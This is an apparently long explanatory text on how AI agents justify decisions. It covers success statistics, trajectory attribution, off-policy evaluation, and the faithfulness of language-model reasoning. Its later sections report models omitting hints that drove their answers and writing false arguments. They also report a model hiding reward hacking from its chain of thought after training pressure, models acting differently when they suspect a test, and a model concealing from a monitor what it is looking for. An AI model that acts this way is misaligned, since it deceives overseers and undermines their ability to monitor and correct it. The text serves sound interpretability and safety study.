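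Storing every attempt takes a lot of memory, so Cruz and colleagues also tested two substitutes. One learns a success estimate alongside Q, using an update that counts completed tasks instead of rewards. The other converts Q directly into a percentage:

P̂ = 1 + ½ log₁₀(Q / R)

where R is the reward for finishing. The full formula also allows for moves that go astray and keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the navigation task, the converted figures typically differed from the counts by less than 10 percentage points.

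Despite its name, the converted figure is not a frequency. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Cruz and colleagues used, a reward ten steps away has a Q of about 0.35 times its full value, which the formula converts to a 77% chance of success even if the robot is certain to get the reward. A long, safe route could therefore look riskier than a short, dangerous one. Cruz and colleagues also applied the formula to a robot arm that sorts objects, where it gave a 59% chance of success for grabbing an object and 38% for moving left. They had no counts for this task to compare with these figures.

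The action with the highest success rate can be the wrong choice, even when the rate is correct, if the rate ignores drawbacks such as delay. After two clear scans, the scouting robot's teammate has a 100% chance of staying unharmed with gear and 97.3% without it. The robot still advises going in without gear, because the remaining danger is too small to justify the delay.

### Tracing a decision to its training data

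Records can also explain how an agent learned to act as it does. The Q-learning version of the scouting robot came to advise against gear after four lucky entries raised its estimate from −1.5 to −0.98. Three safe entries would have raised it only to −1.09, and the robot would still have advised gear, so all four were necessary. The robot could truthfully say that it advises against gear because of those four training runs, though an engineer would recognise that as a poor reason.

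Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, look for such causes in agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes, or *trajectories*. Their method has five steps:

1. Use a neural network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. Group similar trajectories into clusters.
3. Summarise the whole data set in the same way, and again with each cluster left out.
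4. Retrain the agent once for each cluster, without that cluster's trajectories.
5. For the decision in question, find the retrained agents whose actions differ most from the original's. If several tie, choose the one whose data changed least. The cluster missing from its data is the explanation.

This method applies the causal test for a reason to the training data. In a small grid world, some of the training trajectories that influenced a move never came near the agent's position, so a search for similar past situations could have missed them.

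The results are harder to interpret in Seaquest, a video game in which the player controls a submarine. The retrained agents chose a different action from the original agent in 90% to 94% of situations, whichever of the eight clusters was missing. Because removing any cluster changed almost every decision, a changed decision is weak evidence that a particular cluster caused it. Two clusters received 57% of the attributions, although agents trained without them had slightly higher estimated returns than the original. Removing these two clusters also changed the data summary least, so the final selection rule may have favoured them.

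In a study with ten people who knew the grid world well, participants chose a trajectory from the method as the best explanation 70% of the time. Deshmukh and colleagues take the other 30% as a sign that people can miss what influenced an agent, but it could equally mean that the method was sometimes wrong. In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the work and found that the main claims about the method held only in part. They also concluded that the original experiments were too limited to support the claim that people can identify the right trajectories.

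*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) attributes actions to shorter segments of a trajectory, because a long trajectory can contain several kinds of behaviour. *TREX* (2026) extends trajectory explanations to agents with several objectives. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) uses the agent's value function to rank trajectories by importance, which helps engineers decide which ones to inspect. Trajectories selected this way are not a representative sample, so they are not a sound basis for estimating success rates.

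Attribution becomes harder when the agent collects its own data. If the scouting robot is injured early in training, it may stop going in without gear and never collect the records of safe entries without it that would have corrected its estimate. The injury then affects the robot both directly and through the data it never gathers. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by examining one round of training at a time. It measures whether learning from a record pushed the network towards or away from a given action.

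In a driving simulation, researchers traced how an agent learned to slow down when it was close behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had seemed to work well or another action had seemed to work badly, whatever the traffic. Later, the most influential records came mainly from situations where the agent was following another car closely. The method can't show how an early record affected the agent through later rounds.

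### Finding where two policies part

Comparing averages, such as 1.00 against 1.42, doesn't show which decisions make one policy better. On missions with one scan, the scouting robot's policy and the alarm policy both recommend gear after an alarm. They differ only after a clear scan, which occurs at 78% of buildings. In those cases, going in without gear is 0.54 worse on average than going in with it, and 0.78 × 0.54 gives the whole difference of 0.42. The robot can therefore offer a more useful justification: "The alarm policy does worse because you go in without gear after a clear scan."

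Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, automates this search for longer tasks. The method lets the agent follow its own policy until it first reaches a state s, then compares two futures, one in which it continues and one in which it switches to a baseline policy for good. The impact of the switch is

I(s) = V(continue at s) − V(switch at s)

with both values measured from the start of the task. Rewards from before the agent reaches s cancel out. The method calculates the impact for every state and reports the largest.

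Measuring from the start matters because two policies may differ greatly in a state that the agent rarely reaches. In a grid with a goal and a lava pit, Lee compared the best policy with one that takes the shortest path. Comparing the policies' values state by state identified one cell, while the impact measure identified another, right beside the start. Switching there would reduce the expected return by 0.029. In blackjack, Lee compared the best strategy with the dealer's fixed rule of drawing cards until reaching at least 17. The most important difference occurred when the player held 16.

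These comparisons depend on the baseline. The scouting robot's policy looks good beside one that never advises gear, but that is a weak baseline, with a cost of 4.00 per building. Lee's method also requires a finite set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. If designers have to estimate a policy's cost from missions instead, rare injuries make the average unstable. For the alarm policy, the average over 100 missions could easily fall between 0.5 and 2.3, so the policy might look better or worse than always advising gear.

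### Estimating a policy from another policy's records

In medicine, trying out a new policy may be too dangerous. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well it would do from data that people or agents collected while following a different one. A common method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to records in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would have done:

V̂ = (1/N) Σ wᵢGᵢ

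Here Gᵢ is the return in record i and N is the number of records. The weight wᵢ is the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one.

Suppose an earlier robot advised gear at a random 90% of buildings with one clear scan and advised against it at the other 10%. Its 400 records show delays and injuries but not whether a building was dangerous. The teammate went into 40 buildings without gear and was hurt at three of them. The loss from never advising gear after a clear scan can be estimated by giving each of these 40 records a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and the rest a weight of 0. If each injury counts as a loss of 20, the estimate is 3 × 20 × 10 / 400 = 1.5 per building, which is higher than the loss from using gear.

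The estimate depends on just three injuries. With one fewer, it would fall to 1.0, and the two options would look equally good. Longer tasks make the estimate depend even more on a few records because the weights multiply. If the old policy had a 50% chance of matching the new one on each of ten decisions, a record that matches on all ten gets a weight of 1,024.

*Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to find the few records that most affect the estimate, so that an expert can check them. A record's influence is the change in the estimate when the analyst removes that record, divided by the size of the original estimate. In the robot's case, each record of an injury has an influence of about a third.

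Gottesman and colleagues applied this to intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy under evaluation recommended whatever doctors had most often done for the 50 most similar patient states. The method identified six treatment steps, out of 6,863 in the records of 346 patients, that each changed the estimate by more than 5%.

One of them, with an influence of 29%, showed a sudden, untreated drop in blood pressure in a patient who was otherwise stable and alert. An intensive-care doctor judged that the reading was either an error or a brief, unimportant episode. In another case, a patient seemed to deteriorate before receiving treatment, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp. After the researchers corrected these records, neither had an unusual influence.

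The method can also show that the data are insufficient to evaluate the new policy. If an influential record leads to a situation where nobody in the data took the action that the new policy recommends, the next part of the estimate has no basis. In a simulation of cancer treatment, Gottesman and colleagues detected such a gap in a data set whose estimate was wrong by 38%. If the earlier robot had always advised gear after a clear scan, its records would have the same gap.

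An estimate with no influential records can still be wrong. Gottesman and colleagues warn that their checks don't cover every way an evaluation can fail, and that hospital records often leave out factors that affected both the treatment and the result. Such an error can be spread over thousands of records that each look normal to a doctor.

### Which buildings count as similar?

The group of cases behind a statistic is its *reference class*, and the choice of class can reverse the advice. Suppose the 400 buildings with one clear scan were a mix of offices and warehouses:

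| Type of building | Dangerous | Total | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | 6 | 300 | 2% | 0.9%–4.3% |
| Warehouses | 25 | 100 | 25% | 17.5%–34.3% |
| All | 31 | 400 | 7.75% | 5.5%–10.8% |

The average of 7.75% doesn't match either type of building. At an office, going in without gear is the better choice, even though the overall figure is accurate and supports going in with gear. A planner that starts by assuming a 20% chance of danger at every building makes the same mistake. Its belief is consistent with the overall record, but both mislead the teammate.

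Designers have to choose a class that is specific enough to be relevant and large enough to be informative. The teammate might want figures for offices of the same age on the same street, but the robot may have scanned only a handful of those, which would make its interval too wide to use. If designers choose the class after seeing the results, they can often find one that supports the advice they want to give. Fixing the classes in advance and always using the same ones gives the robot's listener some protection against this.

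### When the better action has the worse record

A record of what happened after each action can mislead if the people who chose the actions had a reason for choosing them. Suppose another team uses older gear, which prevents only about half of all injuries. It has records of 800 searches after one clear scan:

| Type of building | Injuries with gear | Injuries without gear |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | 1 of 100 (1%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
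| Warehouses | 36 of 300 (12%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| All | 37 of 400 (9.25%) | 31 of 400 (7.75%) |

Gear at least halves the injury rate in both types of building, yet people who wore it got hurt more often overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. This happened because the team wore gear mostly in warehouses, which are more dangerous. The type of building is a *confounder* because it affected both whether people wore gear and their risk of injury.

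A robot could justify going in without gear by accurately quoting the bottom row. An analyst who knows each building's type can correct the comparison by applying the separate injury rates for each type to the same mix of buildings. For 400 offices and 400 warehouses, the expected number of injuries is 52 if everyone wears gear and 108 if nobody does.

If the team judged the danger by eye without recording what it saw, the analyst can't make this correction. Hospitals face the same problem when doctors give stronger treatment to patients who look sicker in ways the records don't capture. More data of the same kind only makes the misleading rates more precise. Choosing the action at random, as the earlier scouting robot did, removes the problem, but few people would accept that when someone could be injured.

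### When the world or the agent changes

Suppose a clean-up reduces the share of dangerous buildings from 20% to 6%. The chance of danger after one clear scan falls to 2.1%, so the teammate should go in without gear. If 2 of the next 100 buildings with a clear scan are dangerous, the full record contains 33 dangerous buildings out of 500, or 6.6%. That figure is precise but out of date, and it still favours gear. The robot could use only the latest 100 buildings, but these are too few to settle the choice, because their interval runs from 0.5% to 7% and includes the threshold.

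Success rates also become out of date when the agent learns. If a robot fails its first 50 attempts at a task and succeeds in the next 250, its overall success rate is 83%, although it may now succeed every time. After a software update, a good record from the old policy can instead overstate how well the new one performs. A robot that cites its record therefore needs to state which version of its policy the record covers, and over what period.

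### When a statistic explains the decision

A statistic can support a decision even if the agent didn't use it to make that decision. An engineer can test whether the statistic also explains the decision by changing the records behind it and checking whether the decision changes.

| Type of robot | Effect of changing the records |
|---|---|
| Planner with numbers from an expert | None |
| Planner with numbers fitted to the records | The advice can change after refitting |
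| Policy network trained on the records | The advice can change after retraining |
| Robot that looks up past cases when it decides | The advice can change immediately |

The scouting planner uses an expert's numbers, so the 31 dangerous buildings support its advice but don't explain it. They are a useful independent check because they could have shown that the expert was wrong. If the designers had estimated the numbers from those same 400 buildings, the record would help explain the advice, but we would expect it to agree with the robot's belief. Dodson and colleagues' course adviser is closer to this second case, since the probabilities in its model also come from the university's past grades.

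Some learning agents consult past cases when they act. *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (2022) builds explanations from the stored experiences that such an agent relied on most while carrying out its policy. Raising the level of reliance required to include a memory makes the explanation shorter. Because the agent uses these memories to decide, citing them is faithful, but they may be unrepresentative or out of date.

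Policy comparisons often explain a decision that somebody else made. If a company chose the scouting robot's policy because its average cost per building is 1.00 instead of 1.42, the comparison explains the company's choice, but the robot doesn't use it when deciding at the door. The robot whose company's lawyers insist on gear also has an average cost of 1.00 on missions with one scan, so its makers could quote the same comparison even if nobody had calculated it when they chose the policy.

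## Written reasons from language-model agents

A language-model agent can write a sentence in any of the forms described so far without basing it on a stored belief, value or record. If a language model controls the scouting robot and writes "gear usually pays off after a single scan", the sentence could come from a count of past missions or from a phrase common in the training data.

### One account, sentence by sentence

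In another constructed example, a company's nightly sales report crashes, and a software agent fixes it by changing the code that reads dates. An engineer asks why the agent made that change. The agent replies in seven sentences, each in a different form.

| What the agent writes | Form it imitates | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| "The crash happens only on dates without a time zone." | Observation | The error log |
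| "I'm 90% sure the date reader is the cause." | Belief | Results of many fixes the agent called 90% sure |
| "A patch costs less than a rewrite." | Value estimate | Records of what each has cost before |
| "I wanted the report to be ready by morning." | Goal | The agent's instructions, and a rerun without the deadline |
| "Dates without a time zone will now count as London time." | Predicted outcome | A run of the patched program |
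| "I edit shared files only if a test covers them." | Condition on observations | The agent's past edits |
| "This kind of patch usually works." | Statistic | A count of similar patches |

The engineer can check the error log and run the program within minutes. Supporting the last two claims would take records that the agent may never have seen, since an agent can write "usually" even if it has no memory of earlier sessions.

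Most of these checks concern accuracy, but all seven sentences could be true even if the agent changed the date reader because it was following an old comment in the code. To test for this, the engineer can restore the files, delete the comment and run the agent again. Language models often vary from run to run, so one repeat isn't enough. If the agent patches the date reader in 19 of 20 runs with the comment and in 6 of 20 without it, the comment influenced the agent's decision and the account left that out.

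### Before the action, after it and from outside

The text a model writes before it acts is called its *chain of thought*. The model chooses each word based on everything it has written so far, so this text can influence the action. Researchers can test for this influence by editing the text. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, removed remarks such as "this may be a test" from models' reasoning. The models then took covert actions more often, and they took fewer when the researchers added such remarks.

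An explanation that an agent gives after acting can't have influenced the action. The model writes it after rereading the conversation and the log of tool calls, which a different model could also read. The explanation may therefore describe what a sensible agent would have been thinking rather than what this agent was thinking.

A third kind of text comes from a separate tool that translates the network's internal activity into words. AXIS, which explains a self-driving car's actions by simulating changes to the traffic, is also separate from the agent, but it bases its explanations on the car's behaviour.

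### From learned rationales to tests of reasoning

Researchers built agents that gave fluent reasons before language models could act as agents. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2018) asked people to explain their moves aloud while playing Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They trained a neural network to turn a situation and a move into the kind of remark a player would make. They then used the network to generate reasons for the moves of an agent that had learned the game through reinforcement learning.

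If the learner moved left because that action had the highest Q-value, the network might write that the learner moved left to avoid a car. Ehsan and colleagues defined rationalisation as explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had done the same thing, and acknowledged that it doesn't reveal how the agent decided. A listener can check whether there was a car, but the sentence can match the agent's actual reason only by coincidence.

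In a language-model agent, one network produces both the reason and the action, so the two might be connected. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving two models multiple-choice questions with cues that favoured a particular answer. In one test, the right answer to every worked example was (A). In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. Both cues made the models more likely to choose the favoured answer, and the user's suggestion reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported answers biased by these or similar cues, and only one mentioned the cue.

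Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same when half the steps are missing, the model probably didn't need them. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, and on most tasks the larger models depended on it less.

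### Hints that models use but don't mention

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. They asked each question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor favours one option or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a report on this line of research by the Brazilian news outlet Exame.

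In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models learned to do this almost every time but rarely mentioned the hints. Instead, they often wrote false arguments for the wrong answers.

One could run the same test on the scouting robot. After two clear scans, the correct advice is to go in without gear. Suppose the robot advises gear only when its briefing includes the line "the commander likes people to wear gear". It then writes "the sensor misses some threats, so wear gear". The reason is accurate, but it omits what changed the advice. A teammate who read it would think the robot had weighed the danger differently.

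Zaman and Srivastava object that failing to mention a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning unfaithful. They showed that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

This is a fair point about what the hint test measures. The commander's preference might lead the robot to write more about the sensor's misses, and that text might then lead it to advise gear. The misses would be a real step toward the advice, but a written reason that mentions only them would leave out the preference that came first. The teammate still needs to know about that preference, because without the line stating it, the robot would have written something else.

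Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a false argument inside the network of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a calculation that was too hard for it, which involved finding the cosine of a large number and then multiplying by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. By following the network's activity, the researchers found that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to choose the cosine, although its written steps started with the cosine and ended with the answer.

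### When a task needs the written steps

Written reasoning is much better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model can't do the task without it. A network performs a limited amount of computation for each word, but it can use the text it has already written as working memory. Suppose the language model in the scouting robot can't apply Bayes' rule without writing out the steps. It writes down 0.06 for dangerous buildings with a clear scan and 0.72 for safe ones, then divides 0.06 by the total to get 7.7%. If an engineer changes the 0.06 to 0.16 and the model then writes 18%, it was using the written figures to calculate its answer.

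Experiments support this argument. Emmons and colleagues found that chains of thought were more faithful when models needed them to complete the task, according to a summary by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that a 2026 Google model can often keep its reasoning from revealing what a monitor is looking for, but that it does worse on hard tasks when it does so.

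The hint experiments mostly tested tasks where the model could read the answer off a hint and didn't need to write any steps. In such tasks, the steps it does write can play no part in reaching the answer. The low rates at which models disclosed using the hints therefore shouldn't be applied to long programming or planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

Written steps can be necessary to a decision and still leave out part of the reasoning behind it. The robot may actually use the arithmetic it writes down but not explain how it chose the inputs. For example, if the briefing contains two estimates of the initial danger, 20% and 10%, and the commander's preference leads the model to use 20%, the calculation will be correct but won't mention the preference.

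Models also depend less on written reasoning as they improve. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra attributes the loss of transparency partly to greater ability and partly to design, training methods and the wish to save computing power. OpenAI had found earlier that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to check but needs more computation for each answer, so a company that handles millions of requests has a reason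 to prefer the stronger one.

Written reasoning can also make a bad action look acceptable. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of security violations that GPT-6 Astra had committed. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought, according to Exame. OpenAI, which published the result, doesn't state how many records the comparison covered or why the reviewer did worse. It may have accepted the other model's arguments. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, so a reviewer from another company might have done better. In other experiments, reviewers who read the reasoning caught problems that they missed when they saw only the actions.

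### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

The way developers train a model can also make its chain of thought less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacking* to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended. For example, a programming agent might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

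According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and Google didn't use it for any released model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms in the reasoning that relate to hacking | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

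The model was probably cheating more at the end than at the start, although someone who read only its reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating less. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the features that suggest them, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number left out would have risen from 11 to 46.

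Something other than the penalty might have changed how the model wrote during training, so Google looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the part of training that assigned the penalty. In that run, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

A penalty like this can teach a model to omit the incriminating sentence even if the model has no wish to deceive. Training reinforces whatever earns a better score, and a hack scored better without that sentence than with it. Company policy can limit the damage. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Google says it avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning. But a reader of an agent's written reasons usually can't see how its developer trained it, and nothing in the text would reveal such a penalty.

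### Predicting the agent from its reasons

An account written after the action can still be useful if it helps people predict what the agent will do in other cases. Zerilli applies this standard to attributed beliefs, and researchers can test whether an account meets it by changing the input.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's explanations match what influenced its answers. They used one model to rewrite questions so that a single concept changed, such as the gender of a job candidate. They then measured how much each concept affected another model's answers and compared this with how often that model's explanations cited it. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations left out the influence of a person's identity and cited other reasons, such as the person's behaviour. On medical questions, some misrepresented which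 evidence had affected the answers.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable result with newer models. A second language model, the observer, saw how a model had answered one question and predicted its answer to a slightly different one, with or without the model's explanation. Across 18 models and 7,000 altered questions, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the observer's accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. They also helped more than explanations that other, sometimes stronger, models wrote for the same answers. A model's explanation therefore seems to contain information that other models can't easily infer. But Mayne and colleagues judged 5% to 15% of the explanations to be seriously misleading.

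These studies address different questions. An explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit the factor an applicant or patient would most want to know about.

Models do worse when they have to specify the change themselves. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne and colleagues asked models for the smallest change to a case that would alter their own answer. The models typically suggested a change much larger than necessary. When the instructions stressed that the change should be minimal, they often suggested one too small to alter the answer. The scouting planner can compute that it would advise against gear after one clear scan if the initial chance of danger were below 13.6%. A language model in the same position might answer 5%, which would change the advice but is much lower than necessary, or 19%, which would not change it.

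### Stated confidence

"I'm 90% sure" looks like a report of a belief. The engineer can test whether such statements are calibrated by collecting them and comparing them with outcomes. If the software agent said it was 90% sure of each of 200 fixes and 150 of them worked, the success rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 69% to 81%. The agent is overconfident, but its statements can still be useful if the engineer reads "90%" as roughly 75%.

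This correction fails if the agent states the same confidence for everything. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. They suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding test, made up of very difficult academic questions. Each model gave an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The first models tested got fewer than one question in seven right, and their stated confidence typically differed from their actual accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. These figures exaggerate the problem, because the exam includes only questions that leading models had already got wrong. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions will look overconfident on a set chosen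 this way. The figures show how inaccurate stated confidence can be on unfamiliar work, but the models are old by now, so the figures don't show how well current agents do.

Another way to estimate confidence is to ask the agent the same question many times. If the software agent blames the date reader in 12 of 20 attempts, its consistency is 60%, and this measure doesn't rely on the agent's own wording. But an agent can make the same mistake every time, so its consistency also needs checking against results.

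Whether an agent's stated probabilities are calibrated is separate from whether it acts on them. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models' decisions match their stated probabilities. If such a model gives a 90% probability that the date reader caused the crash, that figure is a good guide to what the model will do, but the date reader may still not be the cause.

### Can a model observe its own workings?

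An agent's account of its decision would be more trustworthy if the model had some access to its own internal activity, beyond what it can read in the log. Researchers call this access *introspection*, a technical term that doesn't imply consciousness here.

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an inaccurate account of how it added 36 and 59. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the computation and found that one pathway estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This is how textbooks explain addition, and the training data contains many such explanations. The account justifies the answer, because anyone can follow the steps and get 95, but it doesn't explain how the model got there.

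Other experiments have found that models have some access to information about their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own answers better, although the second had been trained on the same evidence. In one comparison, Llama 70B correctly predicted properties of its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted properties of Llama's answers 31.8% of the time. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks, such as predicting the second letter of a short answer.

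*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the problem of justifying a decision. The researchers chose random weights for features of everyday options, such as the natural light and ceiling height of a flat. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller model on choices that followed these weights, without showing them the weights. The models then stated how heavily they weighed each feature. Their answers correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that their choices revealed. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 for decisions that the training hadn't covered.

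Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense about flats. A software agent trained this way might give a better answer to "how much did the deadline matter?" than one that only imitates human explanations. A correlation of 0.75 still allows large errors about any single feature.

Lindsey (2025) tested introspection directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*:

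1. Record the network's activity when it processes a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtract its activity on other text. What remains is a pattern that represents the concept.
2. Add this pattern to the network's activity during an unrelated conversation.
3. Ask the model whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never reported an injected thought. The model couldn't have learned of the injection from the conversation, so its correct reports must have depended on its internal activity. But it missed most of the injections, and injections are artificial, so an agent that can sometimes notice one may still be unable to report why it changed the date reader.

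### Translating internal activity into text

Instead of asking the model, researchers can use another tool to read its activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built one that produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study:

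1. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives a list of numbers that represents the original model's activity at one point in a text, and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers.
3. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers are close to the original ones.

The description has to contain information about the activity because the reconstructor receives no other input. The descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models studied. For example, they could reveal that a model had inferred a user's occupation from the context.

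Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one scenario described by The Decoder, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It refused to blackmail him and gave an ethical reason. Its visible reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the translation of its activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the translations showed suspicion of a test more than 5% of the time. In most of those ten, the model's own text almost never mentioned it.

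The translation doesn't prove that the ethical reason was false. The model may have refused for that reason while also representing the scenario as artificial, just as a network can hold a belief that has little effect on its choice. To find out whether this representation affected the refusal, researchers would have to suppress it and see whether the model still refused.

The translation may also be wrong, because the verbalizer's training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor and doesn't explicitly reward faithful ones. For the scouting robot's language model, the verbalizer might write "suspects that the sensor is faulty" because the phrase helps recover the right numbers, even if the network represents only a general sense of risk. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, including changes to the prompt.

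A simpler tool, the *Jacobian lens*, uses one fixed calculation for each layer of the network to turn that layer's activity into a list of words. The list can reveal an intermediate concept that the model uses but doesn't write down, but it can also include irrelevant words. An improved version in Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, finds intermediate steps more reliably, partly by discarding noisy data and filtering out spurious words. Even a correct list doesn't show how the concepts fit together. For example, "sensor" and "fault" could come from reasoning that points to a possible fault or from reasoning that rules one out.

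In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team gave such tools a larger role. In the team's update, Lindsey explains that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, and now gives more weight to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Complete understanding has proved difficult, while translation into text is making progress, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it on its deployed models. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

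## What each form does to the listener

Whatever produces a justification, somebody then has to decide whether to act on it. Researchers have measured four effects on that person, and the scouting robot's teammate can illustrate each one:

- *Understanding*: the teammate can predict when the robot will advise gear, or can work out what is wrong with it.
- *Trust*: the teammate believes that the robot will help them get through the search safely.
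- *Compliance*: the teammate follows the advice.
- *Quality of the joint decision*: the teammate wears gear when it is worth the delay and leaves it behind when it isn't.

These effects don't always occur together. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a confidence figure improved people's decisions but made them worse at naming the robot's faulty parts. In Anderson and colleagues' tank game, people who described the agent better didn't always predict its actions better. Trust and compliance also need separate measurements, since a teammate might distrust the robot and still wear gear because the commander is watching. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, makes a similar distinction, describing trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice.

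*Over-reliance* means following advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting advice that is right. A justification that simply makes people more compliant reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, so its effect on their decisions depends on how good the advice is. Suppose an agent recommends one of two options and is right with probability q. If a justification raises the chance that people follow the advice by an amount d, whether or not the advice is right, their chance of choosing correctly changes by

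d × (2q − 1)

If an agent's advice is right 90% of the time, raising compliance by 10 percentage points raises the share of correct decisions by 8 points. If the advice is right 50% of the time, the share doesn't change, and if it is right 30% of the time, the share falls by 4 points. A justification does better than this if it raises compliance with right advice more than compliance with wrong advice.

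### Beliefs against expected results

*Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, 2023) compared several forms of justification in an online treasure hunt. Simulated drones with unreliable treasure detectors flew over a maze and kept a map of the probability that each square hid a treasure. They used this map to recommend a path to the player, who did the digging. When new readings abruptly changed the path, the drones justified the new one by comparing it with the old one.

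*Environment-based* justifications described the surroundings, while *policy-based* ones described the results of following the advice. Each type had a local version, about the next goal, and a global version, about the whole task.

| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Environment-based | Chance of treasure at the old and new goals, before and after the latest readings | The same figures on a coloured probability map of the whole maze |
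| Policy-based | Average number of moves to find a treasure on the new path, against the old one | Average number of treasures found overall on the new path, against the old one |

The probability maps are beliefs, which the drones update with Bayes' rule, as the scouting robot does. "X treasures against Y" is a predicted return in units a player can understand. If the scouting robot switched from gear to no gear after two clear scans, its environment-based justification would be "the chance of danger has fallen from 20% to 2.7%". Its policy-based justification would be "the expected loss is 0.54 without gear and 1 with it".

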